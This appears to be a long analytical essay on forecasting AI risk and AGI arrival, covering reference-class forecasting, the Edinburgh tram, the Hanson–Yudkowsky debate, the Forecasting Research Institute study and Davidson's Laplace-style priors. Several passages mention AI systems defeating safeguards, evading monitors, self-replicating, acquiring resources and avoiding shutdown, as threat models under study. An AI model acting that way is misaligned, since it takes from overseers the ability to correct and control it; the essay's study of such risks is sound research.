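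Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that people respond sensibly to situations they have had no preparation for, and this is the hardest fact for their argument. A brain develops from finite genes and finite experience, so a physical system can cope with an open world without having sampled all of it. Landgrebe and Smith would say that the brain doesn't do this by running a mathematical model. That may be true, but they still need to explain why no machine could do whatever the brain does instead. The point about training data doesn't explain this, because having no guarantee of success doesn't make failure certain.

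Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence from tests of AI systems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks on which the best systems scored nearly 80%. Its staff had examined 138 tasks that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Memorised answers inflated the scores, although some of the flawed tests lowered them by rejecting correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith admit that a bad test doesn't show that an ability is absent. Leaked answers also can't explain a correct solution to a problem nobody had solved.

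### What the failed attempts are worth

Since neither argument supplies a limit, a forecaster can return to the rule and ask how much the lack of a limit adds. Guerzhoy's 2026 taxonomy covers about a dozen proposed limits on thinking machines, starting with Ada Lovelace's remark in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could not originate anything. It includes Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Jerry Fodor's argument that working out which facts matter to a decision is intractable. Many of these proposals amount to claims that machines cannot learn some ability from a feasible amount of data.

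Guerzhoy also finds that even the arguments researchers can state precisely are far from a proof, usually because cognitive science is too undeveloped to supply the definitions. The same obstacle would make a real limit hard to prove, so a *d* of 0.2 seems more reasonable than 0.9, despite the many failed attempts. A value of 0.2 multiplies the odds by only 1.25.

For AI at about human level this hardly matters, because the brain is already strong evidence that such intelligence is possible, although some forecasters of its arrival still put a little prior weight on AGI being impossible. It matters more for systems far above human level. Someone who starts at 60% and takes *d* as 0.2 multiplies odds of 1.5 by 1.25 and ends at about 65%. The fact that no known law prevents such systems therefore accounts for only five percentage points of the final estimate, and the rest comes from the starting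 probability.

### What a calculation would need

In 2025 Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced AI before building one, as physicists had done for atmospheric ignition before the first atomic test. Those physicists could use a theory to decide which quantities to compare and how to overestimate the danger wherever they were unsure.

A calculation for AI would need a theory with at least three parts. The first would predict what a system will try to do based on how developers train it, including in situations unlike any in its training. The second would predict how capable the system will be, in terms that can be compared with its safeguards. The third would give the probability that those safeguards fail when a system that capable tries to defeat them. Each part would also need a worst-case value, so that errors could only make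 the final probability too high. Researchers can measure how often present systems misbehave in tests and how often monitors catch them, but without such a theory they cannot apply those rates to a system more capable than any they have tested. Any probability they give for such a system therefore depends on which existing systems, or other kinds of cases, they consider similar enough to count.

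## Deciding whether past cases are similar enough to forecast from

Reference-class forecasting has its best record on ordinary projects, such as finishing a thesis or building a railway, where counting how earlier cases turned out often predicts the result better than a careful plan does. Whether it can also help with AI depends on why it worked for those projects.

### The curriculum project

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school course on judgement and decision-making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how much longer it would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up, and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten (Flyvbjerg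 2006, *From Nobel Prize to project management*). He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished about eight years later, and schools rarely used the course.

The expert already knew all this when he wrote down his own estimate, but he hadn't thought to use it. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that this is typical, because people tend to see each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They call a forecast built from a project's own details the *inside view*, in contrast to the outside view. The story illustrates the distinction well but is weak evidence for forecasting from the outside view, since it concerns one project and a reference class drawn from one man's memory.

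### Experiments with students

In 1979, Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the *planning fallacy*, the belief that one's own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on 37 psychology students finishing their theses. On average, the students expected to need another 33.9 days but took 55.5. Those averages leave out four students who hadn't finished when the researchers stopped keeping records. Fewer than half of the students finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could.

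Still, students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. People can therefore use the details of a case to predict which projects will be slower than others, even when those details give a poor estimate of how long projects take on average.

In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. One group only predicted when they would finish. Another recalled when they had finished similar assignments before predicting. A third also had to describe how the same thing could happen this time.

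| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Typical error in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Connected them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Remembering past tasks made little difference to students' predictions of when they would finish a new one until they connected those memories to it. Making that connection removed the optimism, but their predictions missed by about as much as before because they were now too late as often as too early.

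The students would not have done better by relying on their own past record either. They remembered usually finishing such assignments about a day before the deadline. This time they finished roughly three days before a one-week deadline and five days before a two-week one. A forecast based on their past assignments would have been much too pessimistic, even though the task was ordinary homework and those assignments looked like the right reference class.

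### Forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues collected evidence on a wider range of questions in forecasting tournaments for US intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. Several thousand volunteers gave probabilities for about 500 questions on world politics and economics, most of which had answers within a year. In 2016 Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Barbara Mellers and Tetlock reported that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in each of the four years. The training included advice to look for comparison classes, and forecasters who cited them in their explanations tended to be more accurate.

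This is less direct evidence for the method than the size of the tournaments suggests, because the training also covered several other techniques, and people who look for comparison classes may be better forecasters for other reasons. But the forecasters chose their own classes for unfamiliar questions, which is closer to forecasting a new technology than predicting homework is.

### Railways, roads and the Edinburgh tram

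Flyvbjerg applied the method to construction costs by finding a class of similar finished projects, working out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and placing the new project in that distribution. In his data, 46 rail projects overran their estimates by an average of 44.7% after inflation, 34 bridges and tunnels by 33.8%, and 172 roads by 20.4%. He found no improvement in cost forecasts over 70 years, which suggests that whatever causes the overruns is stable.

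Based on the rail figures, a planner who wants an even chance of staying within budget should add 40% to the estimated cost. The increase should be 57% for an 80% chance and 68% for a 90% chance.

In October 2004, consultants used this rule on a planned tram line in Edinburgh, which *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes as the first practical use of the method. The promoters expected the line to cost about £320 million, including an allowance for risk. The consultants calculated that the promoters needed £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

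By 2007 Edinburgh had a revised plan for a tram line from the airport to Newhaven, at a cost of £498.1 million. According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), this included a 15% allowance for risk, which the planners were 90% sure would be enough. The line opened in 2014, three years late and stopping short of Newhaven, at a cost of £776 million. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52% after adjusting for inflation, between the rail class's 40% and 57%.

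That comparison makes the rail class look more accurate than it was. The Herald reported that the public inquiry's best estimate for the shortened line was £835.7 million, which included some costs the council had charged to other budgets. Extending the line to Newhaven later cost another £207.3 million. The full line probably overran by more than 57%, so even the cautious rail forecast was too low, though it was much closer than the planners' 15%.

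The planners had also used other classes. In 2005 they classified the tram as "standard civil engineering", a category whose data came from three road projects. The 2007 plan cited seven light-rail schemes in Britain and Ireland, none of which had overrun by more than 25%. Those seven seem a better match than a mixture of metros and high-speed lines, but they were too few to show the worst outcomes. In a later set of 63 light-rail projects, Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that 6% had overrun by at least 143%. Seven projects drawn at random would include no overrun that large about 65% of the time (0.94⁷).

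Flyvbjerg and Budzier also compared the overruns of light rail with those of other rail projects and found them statistically similar, so they advise against leaving the other projects out of the reference class. For this forecast, a tram and a high-speed line are similar enough if their cost overruns follow a similar pattern, even if the projects look different.

### What made these forecasts work

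In the successful uses, forecasters had many past cases, the process behind the outcomes was stable, and results arrived soon enough to show when a reference class was badly chosen. Someone compares the forecast with the outcome after weeks for a thesis and after years for a railway.

Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the method may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record, and that choosing a class is harder for "new and unfamiliar technologies". Many projects avoid this difficulty because they are new only to the people doing them. Edinburgh's planners had never built a modern tram, but many other cities had.

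A McKinsey article that Lovallo co-wrote is more optimistic, claiming that a reference class exists "even for ground-breaking innovations". Its example is the music company EMI, which began selling CT scanners in the 1970s with little experience of medical sales. The scanner was new, but companies had often entered unfamiliar markets. A class of such companies could help forecast EMI's profits, but not whether a scanner would work or what harm it might do.

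### Extending the method to AI

The economist Robin Hanson raised the outside view in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an October 2005 post to a mailing list for people interested in future technology. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about and don't check how long similar ones took.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that no past situation was similar enough to AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he argued that the method needs cases that are close to independent draws from the same distribution. The class was obvious for the curriculum team, because other teams had tried much the same thing and an expert knew how they had fared. Someone who has to invent a class for AI usually already has an answer in mind, and will tend to remember the cases that support it.

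Hanson suggested collecting predictions that something unprecedented would happen, and counting how many came true and how soon. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should use that class rather than all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in "N". Hanson answered that Kahneman and Lovallo set no such strict condition for using the outside view, and he warned that people too readily excuse themselves from using it. He argued that even a crude outside view usually helps, just as simple linear formulas often beat expert judgement.

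The comparison with linear formulas supports Hanson less than it seems to. Researchers tested the formulas on many cases of the same kind, such as patients or job applicants, and found that they work. This is evidence that a crude method can work when the reference class is good, but Yudkowsky was objecting to the class. Hanson's proposed collection could still be useful if somebody set the rules before looking at the results, because people could then count how often such predictions came true instead of arguing about it.

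### Growth modes and failed prophecies

In 2008 Hanson proposed a reference class for the *singularity*, a name for a future period of extremely rapid technological change. He divided the history of animal and human life into *growth modes*, long periods in which some measure of size doubled at a roughly steady rate. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky's 2010 essay in reply, lists Hanson's figures. The last column here divides each doubling time by the next.

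| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 148 times |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | About 1730 | 58 years at first, now about 15 | 57 times |

Hanson projected from this history that the next mode would double every one to two weeks. With the rounded figures, dividing 15 years by each of the three speed-ups gives longer doubling times of about five, three and fourteen weeks. A doubling time of one to two weeks would require a speed-up of roughly 400 to 800 times, larger than any in the table, so the projection also depends on how Hanson fitted the trend.

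These figures describe how fast a new mode would grow if one began. They don't give the probability that one will begin this century, that AI would cause it, or that it would be dangerous.

A blogger writing as "taw" used a different reference class and reached the opposite conclusion. Taw argued that belief in the singularity belongs with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, none of which has come true. But the lack of past successes does not make the probability zero, and the observation selection effect guaranteed some of that lack, since nobody could have recorded a correct prophecy of human extinction. It is also unclear which other beliefs belong in the class. Someone who correctly predicted in 1750 that machines would transform society was also predicting a new world.

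### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side answers with a class that supports its own forecast and neither can win. To show how easy it is to find such a class, he offered another, made up of the origin of life and the arrival of human designers in a world that only evolution had shaped. Those two cases suggest that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will prove far too conservative.

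Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that their reference class was the right one, which doesn't help anyone choose a class beforehand. If one AI system rapidly improves itself, they could compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerates, they could compare that to the start of farming, and if nothing happens, they could compare the forecasts to failed prophecies.

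Yudkowsky accepted the method for ordinary projects. His essay *Planning Fallacy* tells readers to ask how long similar projects took "without considering any of the special properties of this project". If a student has repeatedly planned to finish ten days early and finished one day early, we should still forecast one day early when the student plans to finish eight days early. The new project is like another ball drawn from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. Yudkowsky objected to people using this evidence about homework to justify ignoring arguments about how a self-improving AI would work. For AI, he preferred to reason from causes and make only vague predictions, such as that some AI would eventually improve itself very quickly.

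Hanson replied in the comments that he was not trying to end the discussion. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a scale. People nearer the outside end use surface features that have proved useful in many settings, while people nearer the inside end use ideas about a thing's internal workings and longer chains of inference. He objected that Yudkowsky's causal story relied on ideas about internal workings, such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement", that had too little grounding in experience.

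Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson did not usually try to halt debate, but thought the 2008 post had done so. He asked what was supposed to happen after one person declares that their ideas are closer to the surface. He suggested removing the labels, listing the bare events, and seeing how much they imply about the new case. He thought the inference from the invention of farming to self-improving AI would then look weak. Another reply in the thread proposed checking how well people had done when they relied on ideas like "intelligence" and "self-improvement".

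Both criticisms are sound. Listing the bare events makes a weak analogy easier to spot, and checking a track record does the same for a weak causal story. But neither man had a record of scored forecasts on questions like this one, so the planning experiments could not settle which approach was better. Yudkowsky's "eventually" is also too vague. It is hard to prove wrong, and anyone who has to decide how much to spend on safety this year needs something closer to a number.

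### Whether to stop saying "outside view"

By 2021 people were using "outside view" to mean much more than reference classes. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed the uses he had noticed in conversations about AI, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He listed one well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive under both the outside view and the inside view.

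Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objected that these methods get undeserved credibility from the research on reference classes. His impression was that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. When somebody lowers an estimate because "the outside view says it's unlikely", the listener can't tell whether they have a dataset or only a feeling. Kokotajlo therefore proposed permanently dropping the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method each time. He also distinguished *analogy*, a comparison that can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities, from reference-class forecasting.

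Kokotajlo had heard it said that nobody has seen AGI take off, so any attempt to understand it must use the outside view. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if people had seen many AGI take-offs.

Two reviewers later defended the terms. One found the distinction very useful and pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", but nobody proposes abandoning those words. This reviewer thought the slogan "taboo the outside view" had generally made conversations worse, and wanted people to ask each other what they meant instead. Kokotajlo called this milder advice sensible but stood by his own. The other reviewer agreed that the label had made Hanson's growth modes sound better supported than they were, but still used it to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms.

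Kokotajlo's advice is safer for judging someone's probability estimate, because a reader who learns that a forecast comes from "the outside view" still has to find out what the forecaster counted.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, tested whether discussion could narrow this kind of disagreement. Its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Everyone in the worried group was a specialist in the subject, as were two of the sceptics. The other nine sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

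For eight weeks in 2023 the participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and revised their forecasts. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's final figure was still more than 160 times the sceptics', and many of the people who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the discussion.

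The institute found little sign that the groups disagreed because they had misunderstood each other. Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. The best one they found was whether independent testers would discover that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would have closed only a small part of the gap between the groups.

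Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome for humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such an outcome could happen.

The sceptics and the worried group also started from different past cases. The sceptics generally reasoned that the world changes slowly and that killing everyone would be difficult. The worried group pointed out that when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents, many of the large mammals there died out. Eight weeks of argument did little to make either group give up its reference class, or at least its analogy.

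The institute had chosen these 22 people because they disagreed, so their medians don't represent experts or forecasters in general. The sceptics also put in more time, a median of 80 hours compared with 31 for the worried group. But the study is good evidence that intelligent people can understand each other's arguments and still disagree by a factor of more than a hundred, so it is important to have ways to test the reference classes themselves.

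### Four tests for a reference class

**Are the past cases as similar to the new one as they are to each other?** This is Yudkowsky's condition. Edinburgh's tram meets it, because the tram would not have stood out among the 46 rail projects. Hanson's growth modes also meet it in a way, but only because they differ so much from each other. He measures the first by the size of brains, the second by the number of people and the last by the size of an economy. When the cases vary this much, a forecaster should also check how well the class predicts its own members. Someone who knew only the first two speed-ups, of 148 and 267 times, would have expected the industrial economy to double every three to six years. It doubles about every 15 years, and at first took 58. With an error that large, the class can't support a forecast as narrow as one to two weeks.

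**Did someone set the rule for including cases before counting the outcomes?** The British government published its rail category in 2004, three years before Edinburgh's final plan, so nobody could have shaped it to suit that plan. The tram's promoters chose the road category themselves, while seeking approval for a budget. The worried group's class, "large mammals on continents that humans reached", leaves out the rats and pigeons that flourished alongside people and the elephants that survived in Africa. There may be good reasons for this, but the forecaster should give them before looking at which species died out.

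**Does the same process produce the outcomes?** Rail projects overrun because planners are optimistic and compete for money, and both were true in Edinburgh. The failed prophecies in taw's class came from people's hopes and fears, so they are some evidence about how far to trust excited predictions, including those about AI, but not about what a machine can do. The sceptics' class has a similar weakness. Thousands of years of slow change are reassuring only if the same causes will control the pace once machines can do most research, and nearly all of those years passed before anyone had a computer. The comparison with mammoths hunted by humans also differs in process, because people design AI systems and have some chance to test them first, while mammoths could do neither with humans.

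**Would the opponent's class pass equally well?** The best way to find out is to have each side apply the first three tests to the other's class, since people are much better at finding faults in a comparison they dislike. If only one class passes, the forecaster has a reason to prefer it that doesn't depend on the forecast it produces. If neither passes, both are analogies, which can suggest what to investigate but can't supply a base rate. If both pass, reporting the result from only one hides most of the uncertainty.

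## Estimating when transformative AI arrives from past research efforts

In March 2021 Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's attempt to forecast AGI almost entirely from reference classes, the fullest such attempt so far. Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which most people treat as the start of the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much research and computing went into AI and whether anybody has built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked how probable this person should think it is that AGI will be built by the end of 2036. He chose that year because Karnofsky's 2016 forecast covered the next twenty years.

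### Laplace's rule of succession

By the end of 2020, AI researchers had tried to build transformative AI for 64 years without success. Those failures can't show that the next attempt is certain to fail, but a forecaster who followed Reichenbach and equated probability with observed frequency would put its chance of success at zero.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had considered the opposite case. He asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, for somebody who knows only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Bayes' theorem then leads to the *rule of succession*. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

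(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The result is the same as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before the record began.

For AGI, s is 0 and n is 64, so the chance of success in 2021 is 1/66 and the chance of failure is 65/66. If 2021 fails, the chance that 2022 also fails is 66/67, and so on. Multiplying these gives the chance that all sixteen years to 2036 fail, and almost everything cancels:

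65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

If we apply the same rule in 1956, before any trials, it gives a probability of 1/2 that the first year of research will produce AGI. The chance that the first ten years all fail is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, so the rule implies a 91% chance of AGI within a decade. Ambitious research hardly ever succeeds that fast, and people knew this in 1956, so the starting probability was far too high. That error also inflates the figure for 2036, which the rule calculates by lowering the starting probability for each year of failure since 1956.

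The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance of success in the first decade falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years instead of one, and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

Davidson warns against assuming that something that has lasted Y years will probably last about another Y, a common shortcut that involves the same mistake. By this rule, a building that went up a month ago would come down in about a month, but most buildings last far longer. The shortcut works better for things that have already lasted much longer than anyone expected, because by then their record outweighs people's initial beliefs.

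### The four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's assumption that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, but let the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The start date, after which failures count as evidence. Davidson mainly used 1956.
- The unit of effort that makes up one trial, such as a calendar year of research.
- The first-trial probability, which is the chance that the first unit of effort succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
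- The number of *virtual successes*, the imaginary successes that the forecaster adds to the record before it begins. Laplace's rule adds one. The more there are, the less each real failure lowers the probability.

The updating formula follows from the last two. Call the first-trial probability 1/N and the number of virtual successes v. Virtual successes have to make up 1/N of all the virtual trials, so there must be vN virtual trials. After n real failures, the record contains v successes in vN + n trials, and the probability that the next trial succeeds is

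v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

Suppose a traveller arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. With one virtual success, a traveller who gave a 1/2 chance of rain on the first day should now give 1/12 for the next day. One who began at 1/50 should now give 1/60, a small change, because someone who expects little rain isn't surprised by ten dry days.

The number of virtual successes represents how sure the forecaster is about how difficult the task is. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, 50 failures reduce the chance of success on the next trial to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/150 with one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson thought the last change too small and the first too large, since 50 failures are unsurprising when each trial has a 1 in 100 chance. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly used 1. With that value, a first-trial probability of 1/N means an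 even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials.

Hájek and Jeremy Strasser reviewed the report and connected the number of virtual successes to reference classes. If AGI clearly belonged to one class of projects that had all been about equally hard, a forecaster could be confident of its difficulty and should use many virtual successes. If it might belong to any of several classes that differ widely in difficulty, the forecaster should use few.

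### What the four reference classes imply

The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other input, and Davidson used four reference classes to set it. The figures below are for a trial of one calendar year.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; about 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
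| Transformative technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, Davidson's supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists advances in science and technology with the time each took. Physicists went from not knowing of the electron in 1895 to a nearly complete theory of particles and forces by 1970. Steam engines went on sale in 1712 and supplied 80% of American power by 1860. The advances took 78 years on average, which suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. For the conservative estimate, Davidson divided this by about three, mainly because he had picked advances he knew had succeeded. He also thought AGI might be more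 ambitious than anything on the list, or might require thousands of separate systems. The lower bound of 1/3,000 corresponds to a 3% chance of success in a century of research, and he considered anything lower overconfident.

The average of 78 years depends heavily on the start and end dates Davidson chose. His entry for flight runs from 1900 to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet in 1969. If it had ended with the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903, it would have been three years long. Some entries also end with achievements that nobody was pursuing at the start, such as supplying 80% of American power in the entry that starts in 1712.

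The second class is a check on whether the method gives absurd results for other technologies. Davidson supposed that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in ten years. Each technology's annual chance of arriving is then at most about 1/200. The first-trial probability can be somewhat higher, because the annual chance falls with every year of failure, and he set its limit at 1/100. Expecting fewer than 0.25 arrivals lowers the limit to 1/300. He put very little trust in either limit.

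For the third class, Davidson reasoned that AGI can't be more likely to arrive in a given year than all transformative developments combined. He assumed there have been two such developments, the same number Karnofsky counted. Two in 10,000 years would be one in 5,000 per year, but technology now advances much faster than it did for most of that time. He therefore made the chance in each year proportional to that year's technological progress, which raised the limit to 1/130. This class also gives a way to quantify the common objection that AGI would change too much to be realistic.

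The fourth class has the best data. The research group AI Impacts looked at how long notable conjectures, not selected for difficulty, had remained open, and found that mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year. But proving a theorem is not much like building AGI, so Davidson gave this class the least weight.

Davidson said he chose these four classes because he could get numbers out of them, not because they were the most relevant. Reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply, which would presumably have given lower values. He combined the four by judgement into a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thought a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

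Two of the classes give only upper limits, and Davidson doubted the relevance of the conjectures, so the best guess rests mostly on the first class. That class fails one of the tests for a reference class, because nobody set a rule for including cases before looking at the outcomes. The division by three is meant to correct for the failures this left out, but the factor is a guess, because nobody counted them.

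### A 4% chance by 2036

With one virtual success, the yearly probabilities cancel as they did for Laplace's rule. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is

k/(N + n + k − 1)

With N = 300, n = 64 and k = 16, this is 16/379, or 4.2%. The result is 12% if the first-trial probability is 1/50, 8.9% if it is 1/100, 1.5% if it is 1/1,000 and 0.5% if it is 1/3,000.

If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, there will be 70 failures and ten years left, so the chance of AGI by 2036 will be 10/379, or about 2.6%. The chance falls from 4.2% almost entirely because less time remains. The six extra failures only reduce the annual chance from 1/364 to 1/370, so the chance of AGI in the sixteen years from 2027 would still be 4.2%.

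The record of failure therefore supports much less pessimism than people often suppose. If research had begun in 2021, a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have given a 5.1% chance of AGI by 2036, so 64 years without success lowered the figure by only about one percentage point. A forecaster who uses this method and gets 1% must have believed from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries.

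For the same reason, the start date has little effect once the first-trial probability is low. Starting the count in 1945, when engineers built the first general-purpose digital computer, gives a 4.1% chance. Starting in 2000, about when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, gives 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, since people have arguably been trying to automate their work since then, would add nearly 7,000 failed years and cut the chance to 0.2%, but the early years involved little serious effort toward AGI. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, everything before 1956 amounted to only 139 trials, and the chance came to 3.1%.

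### Counting researchers and computing power

Measuring effort in calendar years gives a year with ten researchers the same weight as a year with ten thousand. Davidson therefore tried a second unit, a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He used a percentage because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 then counts as much as going from one million to two million.

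A field that grows at a steady rate completes the same number of these trials every year, and a faster-growing field completes more. American research grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, while the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. AI was therefore completing roughly two and a half times as many trials per year as a typical field. If 1/300 is right for a typical field, the 64 years to 2020 count as about 160 ordinary years, and the next 16 as about 40. The formula then gives 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8%.

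Faster growth adds to both the past failures and the future attempts, but it raises the probability overall because the 300 in the denominator stays the same. The result depends on what counts as typical growth. It fell to 5.1% when Davidson instead used 8.6%, which is near the top of the range for individual fields.

His third unit was a 1% increase in the most computing used to develop a single AI system. In 2020 GPT-3 held the record, a language model that cost about $4.6 million to train. Davidson assumed that by 2036 the price of computing would fall a hundredfold and the largest training budget would be between $100 million and $100 billion. Under those assumptions, the biggest system of 2036 would use between about 2,000 and 2 million times as much computing as GPT-3.

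Davidson had no direct way to choose a first-trial probability for this unit, so he averaged four methods. One converted the researcher figure into computing. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for an image-recognition task 44-fold in seven years, a little more than five halvings, while total AI research roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing, which gave 7% for the small budget and 13% for the large one.

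The other three methods used estimates from biology. The first assumed an even chance of AGI by the time a system's training uses as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years. The second assumed an even chance by the far larger amount that all animal brains performed during evolution, and the third spread the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude leading up to that amount. The second and third assumed that AGI was out of reach until training used as much computation as a brain performs in two weeks. GPT-3's training used only about 300 times that much, so these two methods left out nearly all the failures since 1956. The average of the four methods was 15%.

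| Unit of effort | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The bottom row uses biological estimates of how much computation AGI might need, so it is not really a forecast from reference classes. The person in isolation was not supposed to know such estimates, and Davidson admitted that using them departed somewhat from the spirit of the exercise. The top row gives the result of the reference classes alone, and readers who also accept the figures for growth in research can use the second row instead.

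### If AGI might be impossible

The model so far assumes that enough effort will eventually produce AGI. Davidson also considered a forecaster who starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. Each year of failure then raises that probability by an amount that depends on how surprising the failures would be if AGI were possible.

If AGI is possible, Laplace's rule gives a 1/65 chance of 64 failures in a row. Failure is certain if AGI is impossible, so the record is 65 times as likely in that case. This raises the probability that AGI is impossible from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 94% (odds of 65 to 4). With a first-trial probability of 1/300 instead, the chance of 64 failures if AGI is possible is 299/363, or 82%. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.2, and the probability that AGI is impossible rises from 20% to 23%.

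| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 failures if AGI is possible | Probability that AGI is impossible, after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 94% | 1.1% |
| 1/10 | 12% | 67% | 5.9% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 37% | 7.9% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 23% | 3.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 94% | 21% | 1.2% |

The last column rises and then falls. Someone who expected AGI almost at once ends up with a lower forecast than someone who expected it to take centuries, because the first person's prediction has failed so badly that the only explanation left is that AGI is impossible. The human brain is good evidence that general intelligence is possible, so Davidson treated the jump to high probabilities of impossibility as a strong reason to reject first-trial probabilities above 1/20.

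The 94% depends on giving the forecaster only two options, and it mostly reflects evidence against Laplace's rule rather than evidence that AGI is impossible. If the forecaster instead starts with 20% on AGI being impossible, 40% on Laplace's rule and 40% on a first-trial probability of 1/300, these become 37%, 1% and 62% after 64 failures.

### The weighted mixture

Davidson's final forecast is a weighted average across the three units of effort. He initially gave each a weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. Averaging 4%, 8%, 15% and zero with these weights gives about 8%. He also reduced the weights of the versions that had made AGI by 2020 most likely, because it had not been developed by then. For example, if two versions start with equal weight, and the failures up to 2020 had a 50% chance under one and a 25% chance under the other, their weights become two-thirds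 and one-third. The final calculation gave 7.5%, which he reported as about 8%.

He repeated this with inputs that all pointed the same way:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
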